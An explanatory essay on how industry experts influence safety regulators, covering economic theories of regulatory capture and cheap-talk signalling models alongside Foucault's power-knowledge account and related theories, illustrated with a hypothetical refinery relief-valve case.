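# How industry experts influence safety regulators, and the power-knowledge analysis of regulatory capture

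## Why safety regulators depend on the industries they regulate

A safety regulator is a public body that oversees an activity because the activity can injure people. Its staff write detailed rules under a general law, license firms and equipment before they go into service, inspect them afterwards, and punish breaches with anything from a warning letter to a closure order. The work is hardest in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and large chemical works, where a malfunction can seriously harm many people outside the firm. Disasters in these industries are rare and very large, and after them critics often accuse the regulator of regulatory capture, meaning that it served the industry instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014) remark in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers seemed to find capture everywhere after the financial crisis of 2007–2009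 and a run of oil spills and mine explosions, but that few had solid evidence for it.

### Who holds the knowledge

Safety regulators learn much of what they know from the firms they oversee, which makes the charge of regulatory capture sound plausible. An official judging whether a cooling pump can safely run for another year needs to know how often it has failed, how it behaved just before it failed, and how the same model has performed at other plants. Nearly all of this information is in the operators' sensor records and maintenance logs. Testing the pump at full pressure requires an expensive rig. The manufacturer has one because it needed it to design the pump, but a government would have to pay for a duplicate and then find enough work for it. Engineers learn a machine by designing, running and repairing it, so most of the people who know this pump well work for its maker or operator,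 or used to. The regulated firm therefore knows more than the regulator about the hazard and how to control it, which economists call an information asymmetry. The firm may still not know enough. With a new technology, both may be guessing, although the firm has more information to base its guesses on.

Changes in the style of regulation have deepened regulators' dependence on industry. Older, prescriptive rules set, for example, the minimum thickness of a pressure vessel, which an inspector can check with a gauge. But rule-writers could not keep up with the variety of plants and the pace of technical change, and over the past forty years many governments have moved towards schemes in which the firm analyses its own hazards and the regulator reviews the analysis. In France, which still uses both methods, the operator of a hazardous site must submit a safety case, a document that shows how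 it prevents and limits accidents. Consultants hired by the operator usually write it. A state inspector then examines it and can demand a critical review by another expert, but the operator selects and hires that expert too. A national institute, Ineris, gives the authorities technical support and helps to train inspectors, but it also provides services to companies.

Governments therefore face a dilemma that scholars of regulation have studied for decades. A regulator that stays close to the industry, through frequent visits, joint committees and staff who have worked in the plants, is well informed. The firms benefit too, because official approval helps keep the public willing to let them operate. But the regulator may come to share the industry's outlook, and rival industries, campaigners and opposition parties will say it has done so whether or not it has. A regulator that keeps its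 distance looks independent but knows less. It still needs the firm's data, and is less able to notice what the firm has left out. The standard remedies (fail-safe hardware, better-designed agencies, lay participation and tougher legal liability) have been proposed repeatedly for thirty years without solving the problem.

### How the idea of capture developed

People have long suspected that regulators who work closely with an industry come to favour it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of the earliest American national regulators. Olney wrote that the older the commission became, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter proves only what one lawyer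 with a stake in the matter expected. It nonetheless inspired the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) became the standard source for the view that agencies have a life cycle.

*Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) found little support for the view that an agency grows rigid with age, loses general political support and falls under the influence of the interest it regulates. It followed eight agencies over their entire lives and found that ageing agencies did not necessarily lose support, and became neither more rigid nor more captured. The view is intuitive because the public that demanded the agency moves on to other worries while the firms stay. In Weingast's (1978) model, however, the process can reverse. Producers dominate an agency while voters ignore the issue, and lose their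 hold when a mass public takes it up. That seems to fit safety regulation better, since a single accident can make an obscure agency front-page news.

Bernstein was more cautious about capture than the theory named after him suggests. In his 1961 article *The Regulatory Process*, he complained that the claim of capture gained credence "partly by repetition" and that scholars had rarely studied it in depth. He also treated safety programmes as a separate case. He thought regulators and firms largely agree there on what the public interest is, since "no firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor or market an unsafe vaccine." This is true, but two parties who both want a safe reactor can still disagree about how safe it should be, how much that should cost, and whose calculations to use. A regulator who takes the agreement for granted may stop asking these questions. Bernstein saw part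 of this difficulty when he wrote that the line between regulating an industry and promoting it may blur or vanish where a technology is new and changing fast.

Ten years later, the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it then works primarily for their benefit. The state can coerce people and firms cannot, so industries seek to use the state's power to obtain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, controls on rival products, and fixed prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries can obtain such policies in a democracy because each voter loses too little from them to bother learning about them, while each firm stands to gain a great deal.

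Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though almost every later discussion of capture cites it. They think Stigler overclaimed. Within a few years of his paper, the federal government had deregulated airlines and trucking, and businesses were fighting new environmental and consumer rules, often without success. His statistics were also open to other interpretations. Stigler found that American states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran shorter hauls and so competed with trucks most directly, and he inferred that the railroads had shaped the limits. But long hauls may just reflect a thinly populated state, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

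Stigler's cases also concern prices and market entry, whereas a company that drills offshore wells has no obvious reason to want more inspection of wells. But Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour large firms. An established drug company, for example, can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe far more easily than a small innovator can. In high-hazard industries, though, people mostly have the reverse of Stigler's concern, fearing that firms will get weak rules, or strong rules that nobody enforces.

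### A narrower definition

Carpenter and Moss, a political scientist and a policy historian, tried to make the concept of regulatory capture strict enough to test. They define it as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it.

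Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that an opponent could show the claim to be mistaken. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the settled will of democratic majorities or a calculation of costs and benefits should define that interest. Regulation must depart from it consistently or repeatedly, so one bad decision is not enough. The industry must also have knowingly pushed for the departure. Showing that the industry benefited from a rule proves little, because firms can also benefit from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, official mistakes, or a rule that serves everybody. Aircraft makers, for example, gain from rules that help passengers trust aircraft. These requirements are so strict that Carpenter and Moss could not name a case that indisputably meets them.

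Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the harm is so great that the public would gain if the government abolished the regulation or replaced both the policy and the agency. The distinction depends on the harm to the public, not on officials' loyalty to the firms, so a regulator that cared only for the industry could still count as weakly captured if its rules left the public better off. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence of capture is usually a reason to repair an agency, whereas Stigler's followers took it as a reason to close one.

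Regulatory capture has several named variants. Corrosive capture, Carpenter and Moss's term, is influence that makes rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires, and it matters most for dangerous technologies. Information capture is influence that a firm gains by controlling a regulator's technical information or by overwhelming the regulator with it. Cultural capture, an idea from the legal scholar James Kwak, is the social and psychological process that brings regulators' beliefs and conduct into line with those of the firms, without bribes or threats. Cultural capture fits the definition of capture badly, because Carpenter and Moss insist that even in this case firms must have deliberately set out to shape how officials think. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of their book, Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet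 that standard but still considers it pervasive.

### Four explanations for one lenient decision

Much of the confusion about capture comes from treating every lenient decision as capture. Suppose an inspector at a refinery finds that a relief valve, which lets gas escape before a vessel bursts, opened slightly late at its last test. She could stop the unit until the firm replaces the valve, but she lets the unit run until the planned shutdown in four months.

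An inspector's decision to leave an old, drifting valve in service could have any of four explanations, and the entry in the inspection file could be word for word the same in each case. She may have had good advice. The firm's engineer showed her complete records for valves of the same make, which drift this far and then stop, and she checked his argument and found it sound. Or she may have made an error. She took the vessel's strength from the wrong data sheet, with no help from the firm, and on another day the slip could have gone against it. She may also have been following political direction, because a minister who feared a winter fuel shortage had told the agency to close only what was immediately dangerous. Some may think that policy reckless, but an elected government chose it and voters can punish it. Finally, the explanation might be capture. To keep old valves in service, the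 firm has for years complained to her superiors about every strict finding and found well-paid posts for inspectors who went easy, and her decision is one of dozens like it.

These distinctions matter in actual disputes about capture. Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture from industry's heavy and successful participation in US transport rulemaking, but Wallach objects that her data would look the same if the businesses had simply had the better arguments. He also reports Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's view that American mine inspectors' leniency varies with the party in power, a pattern they call "conditional forbearance". He relays Christopher Carrigan's defence of the Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator at the time of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from the industry, but Carrigan argues that the agency's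 preference for production over caution followed a broad public consensus in favour of drilling. If so, hiring more honest inspectors would do little to change the policy, because it came from above.

Posner raised a similar possibility in the 1970s in *Theories of Economic Regulation*. He called capture "a poor term" and described a rival view in which reasonably competent agencies pursue bad goals set by the legislature. But political direction does not rule out capture, because an industry can lobby the minister as well as the inspector, and Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers the capture of legislatures.

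In a harder version of the valve case, the firm hides nothing, offers no favours and makes no threats, and its engineer believes what he says. But his records come from valves in clean service, because that is what the industry's test method measures. The inspector learned to judge valves by the same method, perhaps on the same course. Nobody has recorded what happens when residue builds up inside them, so she does not ask. Calling her decision an error would blame her for a gap that her whole profession shares. No politician influenced the decision, and it is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the industry did not intend it. Yet the industry's knowledge limited which dangers she could consider. Economists who write about capture usually look for the interest that a decision served, while the power-knowledge account, which derives from the French philosopher Michel Foucault,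 starts from how power and accepted knowledge sustain each other.

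## How selective information steers a regulator: the economic models

An industry can influence officials' decisions without favours or threats if they must rely on it to learn how dangerous its plants are. Economists have studied the extent of this influence using models in which the regulator is honest, reasons well, and knows that her adviser has his own interests. Even in these models, she learns only part of what he knows, and she may do best to let him decide.

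### Why a biased expert can only be vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows a fact that a receiver needs. He sends her a message, she chooses an action, and her action determines how well off they both are. Sending a message, true or false, does not itself make him worse off, and she cannot check whether it is true. Economists call this cheap talk. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, works through a version with simple numbers that applies easily to safety regulation.

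Suppose a plant's hazard is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The industry's expert knows the number, but the regulator knows only the range. She sets the stringency of the rules and wants it to equal the hazard. He wants it 0.1 lower because his firm pays for the precautions, and she knows this. (If the hazard is below 0.1, he wants a stringency below 0, which is milder than she would want for any plant.) Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual stringency and the one they wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

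The regulator cannot rely on the expert to report the exact hazard. If she believed any number she heard, an expert who knew that the hazard was 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the stringency he wanted. She can foresee this and add 0.1 to every report, but then he will report 0.4. He can offset any correction she makes by lowering his report further by the same amount.

Vaguer reports work better. Suppose the expert can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7. If he says "low", the regulator knows that the hazard lies between 0 and 0.7 and sets stringency at the midpoint, 0.35. If he says "high", she sets it at 0.85. He can no longer understate the hazard slightly, because he can choose only between these two outcomes. If the hazard is 0.8, he wants a stringency of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so he truthfully says "high". If the hazard is 0.65, he wants 0.55, which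 is closer to 0.35, so he truthfully says "low". At exactly 0.7, he wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both stringency levels.

The line between "low" and "high" has to be where the expert is indifferent between the regulator's two responses. If the regulator drew it at 0.5, she would respond with 0.25 or 0.75. An expert who saw a hazard of 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, and would falsely say "low". For a bias b, the line c must satisfy c − b = c/2 + 1/4, where the right-hand side is halfway between the two responses. This gives c = 1/2 + 2b, or 0.7 when b is 0.1, so "low" covers 70 per cent of cases and "high" covers 30 per cent. The regulator learns less from "low" than from "high" because the expert would prefer to say "low".

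A third word would not help, because this expert can make at most two reports credible. In this version of the model, each band of hazards must be narrower than the band below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, and three such bands add up to 1 only if the top one has a negative width. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender reveals only which band the truth lies in whenever the two sides are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only its own behaviour. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow closer.

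The regulator's average loss within a band is the band's width squared, divided by 12. Weighting each band's loss by how often the hazard falls in that band gives an overall average of 0.7 × 0.49/12 + 0.3 × 0.09/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, she would always set 0.5, and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The biased source's advice removes more than 60 per cent of that loss, even though it tells her only which of the two bands the hazard is in.

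The expert also suffers because he cannot be precise. His average loss is 0.041 with two reports and would be 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which he says anything and the regulator ignores it. But both prefer the informative equilibrium, and Crawford and Sobel argued informally that it is the natural one to expect.

### When an honest regulator lets the industry decide

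The regulator could also let the expert make the decision. He would then always set stringency 0.1 below the hazard, and her loss would be 0.1 squared, or 0.01. This is less than a third of her loss when she takes his advice and decides for herself. The table gives the same calculation for other biases. Without advice, her loss is 0.0833 in every row.

| Expert's bias | Most reports he can make credible | Her loss if he advises | Her loss if he decides |
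|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

At a bias of 0.25, the dividing line reaches 1, the band for "high" disappears, and nothing the expert says is credible. The regulator would still gain by letting the expert decide, because he would use what he knows. She does better to decide without his information only when the bias exceeds about 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

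Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking for his advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. So an honest regulator may rationally hand decisions to an expert she knows is biased, and the less she knows, the more bias she should accept. Aviation regulators, for example, let manufacturers' own engineers approve parts of their designs. In the model, the regulator delegates because the alternatives serve the public worse, though an outsider who saw a long run of decisions that all favor the industry might call it capture.

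An agency that delegates a decision to an expert will usually want to keep a veto, but Dessein found that a veto typically makes the delegating party worse off unless its conflict of interest with the expert is extreme. The likely reason is that an expert who fears a veto has to propose what the agency will accept, which gives him an incentive to distort the information his proposals convey.

Safety regulators often cannot choose a degree of stringency, because they must either grant a licence or refuse it. A regulator who keeps this decision may then reach the same outcome as if she had left it to the expert. Suppose she would license any plant with an expected hazard below 0.5, and the expert would license any plant below 0.6. He recommends approval whenever the hazard is below 0.6. The average hazard of the plants he recommends is 0.3, so she approves them all, including those between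 0.5 and 0.6 that she would have refused had she known their hazard.

Two features of the model may make delegation look better than it is in a high-hazard industry. The model measures losses by squared distance, so a rule that is too lax counts as no worse than one that is equally too strict. If lax errors are ten times as bad, the regulator should prefer deciding in ignorance once the expert's bias passes about 0.14, instead of 0.29. The model also assumes that the expert knows the hazard from the start, whereas real experts choose which tests to run. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, in the *American Economic Review*, shows that an expert who will make the decision himself gathers the information most useful to himself. If he has to persuade the regulator instead, she discounts advice based on that kind of information, which can lead him to gather facts that are equally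 useful to both of them. Delegation may therefore change what anyone learns about the plant.

### Complexity and agency capacity

The case for delegation depends on how little the regulator knows, which a government can change. Suppose her own engineers can tell which quarter of the scale a plant's hazard falls in. If she decides alone, she loses only about 0.005, half of what she would lose by delegating to an expert with a bias of 0.1. She should therefore keep the decision, even though he still knows far more than she does. Her staff only need to reduce her uncertainty until her remaining errors do less harm than his bias would, which doesn't require matching the industry's knowledge.

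Complexity has the opposite effect. If the hazard could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, her loss from deciding alone would quadruple, and she would tolerate twice the bias before taking the decision back. The political scientist Nolan McCarty examined this problem with financial regulation in mind in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014). After the crisis of 2007–2009, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while opponents wanted the government to leave the industry's structure alone. McCarty recounts how the Dodd-Frank reform law took a middle position, keeping the industry's structure but giving the agencies more capacity and power to monitor it. How well this works depends on the agencies' capacity. Where a field is complex and the agency is weak, officials rely on the industry's expertise, and their decisions move closer to what the industry wants even if nobody has corrupted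 them. Breaking up a bank, whatever its other drawbacks, requires less continuing knowledge of what the bank is doing.

### Hidden records and silent agencies

An inspector can check a maintenance log and a court can punish a firm for forging one, so much of what firms tell safety regulators is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end are models in which the expert can withhold evidence but cannot lie.

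A sceptical regulator is in a strong position against an expert who can withhold information but not falsify it, provided she knows which records exist. She can treat any missing record as the worst possible one. Firms with good records will then produce them, firms with middling records will produce theirs to avoid being taken for bad ones, and soon only the worst firms will have reason to stay silent. If she does not know which records exist, she cannot distinguish a firm that ran five tests and submitted the two best results from one that ran only two. Selective reporting therefore does most harm where the firm decides which measurements to make and need not announce them beforehand.

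An agency can also withhold evidence from the politicians above it. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled this with a regulated firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the terms of regulation. The agency sometimes discovers that the firm's costs are lower than Congress believes. If the agency reports this, Congress will cut what it lets the firm earn, so the firm has a strong incentive to reward officials for keeping quiet.

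Congress can respond by reducing what the firm gains from silence. If it pays a fixed price of 100 for a service that secretly costs 80, the firm keeps 20 and would give up anything less than that to hide the true cost. If Congress instead reimburses actual costs and lets the firm keep a quarter of any saving below 100, the secret is worth only 5. Economists call such a contract low-powered because it also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the risk of agencies protecting producers pushes governments towards such contracts. The risk of capture therefore harms the public by lowering efficiency, even if no official ever takes a favour.

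Laffont and Tirole also disagreed with the view that regulation goes to whichever group will pay most for it. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, they argue that an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress staying ignorant than when it benefits from Congress finding out. An agency's main asset is its knowledge, and the easiest favor for it to sell is withholding that knowledge from Congress. A firm that wants a fault kept quiet therefore has an advantage over residents who want it disclosed, even if the residents care just as much.

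The formal results concern costs and prices, so applying them to safety takes some care. Carpenter and Moss complain that the models in Laffont and Tirole's later book, and in a similar one by Grossman and Helpman, lack empirical tests and have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. The remedy is also harder to apply to safety. A government can rewrite a contract so that a firm gains less from hiding its costs, but if a cracked vessel means closing a plant for a year, the firm will lose a year's output whatever the contract says.

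An agency that stands between politicians and information does not always serve the industry. In Tai's model (*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, 2025), the key information comes from an outside party, and an agency with its own policy preferences can induce that party to produce better information than a political leader could. For example, a firm might run a more thorough test to satisfy a sceptical agency than to satisfy a friendly minister. Tai suggests that governments may design agencies partly to limit the capture of elected officials.

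### Capture by sheer volume

These models assume that reading takes the regulator no time or effort. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner starts from the opposite premise, that reading takes a lot of work and American law lets anyone make an agency read more. She studies information capture through excess, in which companies can gain control over an agency's rulemaking because their submissions take so much work to process. Her main examples are the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxics.

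Wagner attributes the problem to Congress and the courts, which failed to make participants sift and condense what they submit. She does not blame the open-government reforms of the 1970s, which gave the public access to agency records and proceedings. An agency must consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule, and the law does not limit their length or number. Courts, by contrast, limit the pages, margins and even the font size of appeal briefs, so lawyers have to find their best points before they file. Wagner calls the lack of such limits in rulemaking "filter failure". A company can submit letters, technical memoranda, comments and petitions for reconsideration throughout the life of a rule, and leave the agency to work out which of them matter.

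The volume of information does harm partly by driving public interest groups away. These groups depend on donors, who respond more to clear dangers than to disputes about the details of a measurement. As the file grows thicker and more technical, taking part becomes more expensive for a group and brings it less in return. Some groups drop out midway. The agency is then left with one well-funded side, which also makes most of the threats to sue, and no opponents to point out which of that side's claims are weak or irrelevant. Researchers have gauged this imbalance for pollution rules and AI rules by counting public comments. Wagner argues that the pressure probably affects some of officials' choices, not that they give in on every point. She writes that when deadlines are close, even staff who believe in the agency's mission may be relieved to have industry draft the rule.

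Wagner argues that information capture can succeed against officials who are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. A cautious company lawyer who puts every argument on file in case of a lawsuit unintentionally adds to the flood of information. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because their definition requires intent. But an accidental flood harms the public as much as a deliberate one, and asking companies to behave honestly would not stop it. Wagner would instead change the incentives. For example, she proposes that judges defer to an agency according to how vigorous and balanced the participation in its rulemaking was, rather than how reasonable they find the result.

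### Why rival experts can help

A regulator who hears from two experts can compare their reports. Suppose a trade union's expert also knows the hazard and wants stringency 0.1 above it, while the industry's expert still wants it 0.1 below. The regulator asks both for an exact figure, follows it if they agree, and sets an extreme stringency if they do not. If the hazard is 0.6 and the union's expert reports 0.6, an industry expert who reports 0.5 faces a stringency of 1 instead of 0.6. He does better to tell the truth, and so does the union's expert. Wolitzky notes that this argument works whenever the range of hazards and responses is large compared with the experts' biases.

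Taken literally, the scheme is hard to believe. The regulator must be ready to impose an extreme rule over a small disagreement, and she must then convince herself that the hazard really is extreme. Honest experts also disagree, so they would trigger the penalty by accident.

Opposed interests also help by preventing collusion between experts. Two industry experts could agree to report 0.5 when the hazard is 0.6, and both would get what they want. An industry expert and a union expert could not make that deal, because any false figure that suits one hurts the other. Where records can be verified, each side will also produce the documents that the other would rather leave out.

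A similar effect can occur inside a government. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a junior official who reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters what reaches the minister, which can make it safer for the junior official to be truthful. For some degrees of conflict, the minister does better with this arrangement than by delegating the decision, which reverses Dessein's result.

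All of this requires the second expert to know the hazard. A union whose members run the plant may know it well, but a campaign group with no access to the sensor records can only question the industry's figures. Wagner's argument also implies that a rival will not raise objections if it cannot afford to read the file.

### What the models take for granted

The regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model does not know the hazard, but she knows the range it lies in, how likely each value is, and exactly how far the expert's wishes differ from hers. Real regulators have to estimate all of this, often from information the industry supplied.

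Theorists have relaxed the assumption that the hazard is a single number. Wolitzky describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on a seller with two goods whose customer will buy at most one. The seller cannot credibly praise both, but he can credibly say which is better because he earns the same from either. Saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a firm that wants as few inspections as possible, but does not mind which of its units gets them, could honestly tell an inspector which unit is worse. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference for one unit might determine the firm's answer.

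Even with a second number, the model assumes that both sides agree on what the numbers measure. The expert and the regulator start with the same list of possible hazards and the same method of telling them apart, and they differ only over how much precaution each level of hazard deserves. In the case of the drifting relief valve, the engineer was sincere and the inspector had learned the same test method, which covered only valves in clean service. If they also want the same level of safety, the bias is zero, and the model predicts that he tells her everything he knows and that she loses nothing, although neither of them has considered what residue does to the valve.

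## The power-knowledge account of expert influence

The economic models assume that the regulator and the industry already share a list of hazards. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) studied how such lists come to exist. His thesis, power-knowledge, is that power relations and bodies of knowledge produce and sustain each other. Safety researchers have used it to explain how experts can limit a regulator's choices even when nobody lies, lobbies or offers favours.

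### Foucault's thesis

The thesis grew out of histories of prisons, hospitals and schools. According to Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1977), doctors once inspected French hospitals quickly and irregularly. By 1771 the Hôtel-Dieu in Paris had a resident physician on duty day and night. Hospital staff kept registers of diseases, cures and deaths, and officials pooled the figures for whole towns. Hospitals that had been little more than poorhouses became places where doctors trained and built up medical knowledge, and the doctors gained authority over the religious staff. The registers helped doctors follow epidemics and compare treatments, but they also made each patient a "case", a person whom others could describe, measure against a norm and correct.

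Foucault concluded that power should not be described only as something that forbids, censors or conceals, because it also "produces reality". In another passage, which Jensen and Richardson quote in *Creating new knowledges*, he wrote that power and knowledge "directly imply one another". He urged his readers to give up the common assumption that knowledge is sound only if those who produce it stand apart from power. Knowledge tied to power can still be true, and the hospital registers did show where an epidemic was starting.

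*Power/Knowledge* (1980), a collection of Foucault's interviews and lectures, adds the idea of a "regime of truth", a society's way of sorting true statements from false ones, including the methods it trusts and the people it authorises to speak. Foucault uses the word "discourse" for the concepts, measurements and accepted ways of speaking that settle what can be said with authority on a subject. For example, if a cleaner and a consultant make the same remark about a patient, only the consultant's remark is likely to change the treatment.

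Foucault gave his fullest general account of power in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976). He argued that people exercise power over one another from countless positions, in unequal and shifting relations, and that no ruler or class owns it. He called these relations "intentional and nonsubjective", meaning that people openly pursue local aims and their tactics then combine into a larger strategy that nobody may have designed. Carpenter and Moss call something capture only if the industry knowingly pushed for it, whereas Foucault would expect to find a clear pattern of advantage in many cases without such a push.

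Foucault also insisted that there is resistance wherever there is power, and that it comes from within the power relationship. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder, and their categories helped the authorities control people. But the people they had classified began to argue for their own legitimacy, often in the psychiatrists' vocabulary. He called this a "reverse" discourse. A set of concepts can therefore strengthen one side at first and later help its opponents.

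### How a measure can narrow a regulator's view

The relief valve can show how this might work in safety regulation. Someone first names the hazard and decides how to measure it. Engineers call the problem "drift" and define it as the difference between the pressure at which a valve should open and the pressure at which it does open when tested clean on a bench. Without this measure, an inspector could not order a firm to replace a valve, because she could not show that anything was wrong with it.

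Some people then become qualified to speak about drift. Manufacturers' laboratories measure it, colleges teach the method, and inspectors earn certificates in it. A fitter who scrapes residue out of valves every spring may know a lot about why they stick, but he has no certificate or measurements.

Once there are qualified people and an agreed measure, the regulator writes its rules in those terms. For example, a valve passes if it opens within a few per cent of the right pressure. Firms buy test benches, inspectors carry forms with a box for the result, and thousands of results pile up in databases. Changing the measure would be expensive even if everybody had doubts about it.

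After that, other concerns become hard to state. The fitter tells the inspector that the residue worries him. She asks how much drift it causes, and he cannot answer, because the bench test uses clean valves. Her form has no box for residue, so even if she believes him, she has nothing to enforce. Without data, residue also looks harmless, so nobody has a reason to pay for a test.

Everyone involved has behaved sensibly, and the manufacturer may have gained nothing from the omission. The fitter's union could still challenge it by running the standard bench test on fouled valves and reporting the results as drift, which inspectors would find hard to ignore. This would be a reverse discourse, since the union would use the engineers' own measure to show what their method leaves out.

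Foucault might have hesitated to apply his thesis to valves. In a 1977 interview, *Truth and Power*, he thought it was too much to ask how power shapes physics or chemistry, and he asked about psychiatry and medicine instead. Residue will jam a valve whatever people call it, and after an explosion it would eventually be clear that the fitter was right. But regulators also decide which failures to test for, how much drift to tolerate, and whose reports to act on. The power-knowledge account is most plausible for these decisions, because physics does not settle them.

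### Related theories

Other theorists have argued that people can be powerful without winning open disputes. The British political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In the first, one side gets its way in an open conflict. In the second, it keeps a conflict off the agenda. In the third, it shapes what others believe and want, so that they never form a complaint. Lukes drew heavily on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson thought the company's reputation for power had been enough to discourage people from raising the issue, with little need for lobbying.

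Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, applies Lukes's idea to regulators. Her ethnography of digital trade rules describes how lobbyists take ideas already familiar to policymakers and extend them into new accounts of what the public interest requires. Officials adopt these accounts in their research and in law, and the outcome looks like a consensus. Li calls this capture. Because the lobbyists act deliberately, her case is much closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition than the valve case.

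The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci wrote about hegemony in the notebooks he kept in prison between 1929 and 1935. He argued that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force. It makes concessions to other groups and draws them into alliances, and its view of the world becomes common sense through schools, churches and newspapers. A Gramscian would ask why workers at a dangerous plant defend it as essential to the town, and what the owners gave them in return.

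Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, developed the idea of co-production in *States of Knowledge* (2004). She argues that expert knowledge and the institutions that use it to govern take shape together, so neither fully explains the other. Much of her evidence comes from comparing countries that use the same science but regulate differently.

| Theory | Where power lies | Must anyone intend the result? | What would count as evidence |
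|---|---|---|---|
| Power-knowledge (Foucault) | In everyday relations and in methods such as tests, records and forms | No, although people intend their own local moves | A history of how a measure came into use, who gained authority from it, and which concerns dropped out |
| Third dimension of power (Lukes) | With people or groups who can shape what others want | No, but they must have been able to act differently | Signs that people would have objected in other conditions, such as a similar town without the dominant firm |
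| Hegemony (Gramsci) | With a ruling class and its allies | In part, since leaders organise consent but common sense also builds up unplanned | Concessions and alliances, and weaker groups defending the rulers' interests as everyone's |
| Co-production (Jasanoff) | In knowledge and institutions that form together | No | Countries where the same science supports different regulators and different standards of proof |

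Lukes's theory is the easiest of these to use in an accusation because it identifies someone who could have acted otherwise. The accuser must also know what people would want if nobody had shaped their wishes. That is fairly safe to guess for air pollution, but much harder for a small risk from a plant that employs half the town.

*Beyond regulatory capture* (Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg, 2018) applies the idea of co-production to high-hazard industries. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg object that most research on capture treats expertise as knowledge and skill that experts create outside politics, and that a regulator could therefore obtain in a neutral form. In their view, experts develop their knowledge within political processes, and it carries values. They illustrate this with the history of the standards that protect the American power grid from cyberattack. For example, a control-room engineer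 may think a system is safe as long as the electricity flows, while a computer security specialist may want to shut down a machine that might be compromised. Both can be competent and honest, so finding out who pays them will not resolve their disagreement. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg keep the concept of capture, but want researchers to study also how experts came to know what they know, and how people with different ways of knowing negotiate.

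### When a safety method displaces older knowledge

Safety experts also have this kind of power. *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) traces how "safety culture", a term that regulators and companies now use routinely, became something that experts could study and measure. Psychologists and sociologists had been studying organisations for decades, and a series of disasters created a political need to explain accidents by more than a broken part or a careless operator. International nuclear experts used the term in their reports on the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, found 10 references to the term before 1991 and fewer than 200 from 1991 to 2000, but about 2,500 in total by the time of the study.

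The term "safety culture" spread although researchers never agreed on what it meant. One review that Henriqson and colleagues cite found that only 8 of 27 studies had defined it. Anthropologists tend to treat culture as something an organisation does, which nobody can simply install, while management researchers treat it as something an organisation has, which managers can measure and improve. But the same three statements recur in nuclear power, aviation and health care: safety is the core value, managers must be committed to it, and so must workers. Researchers build these statements into questionnaires, and regulators put them into guidance. Companies organise themselves to satisfy the guidance, and researchers then study those companies.

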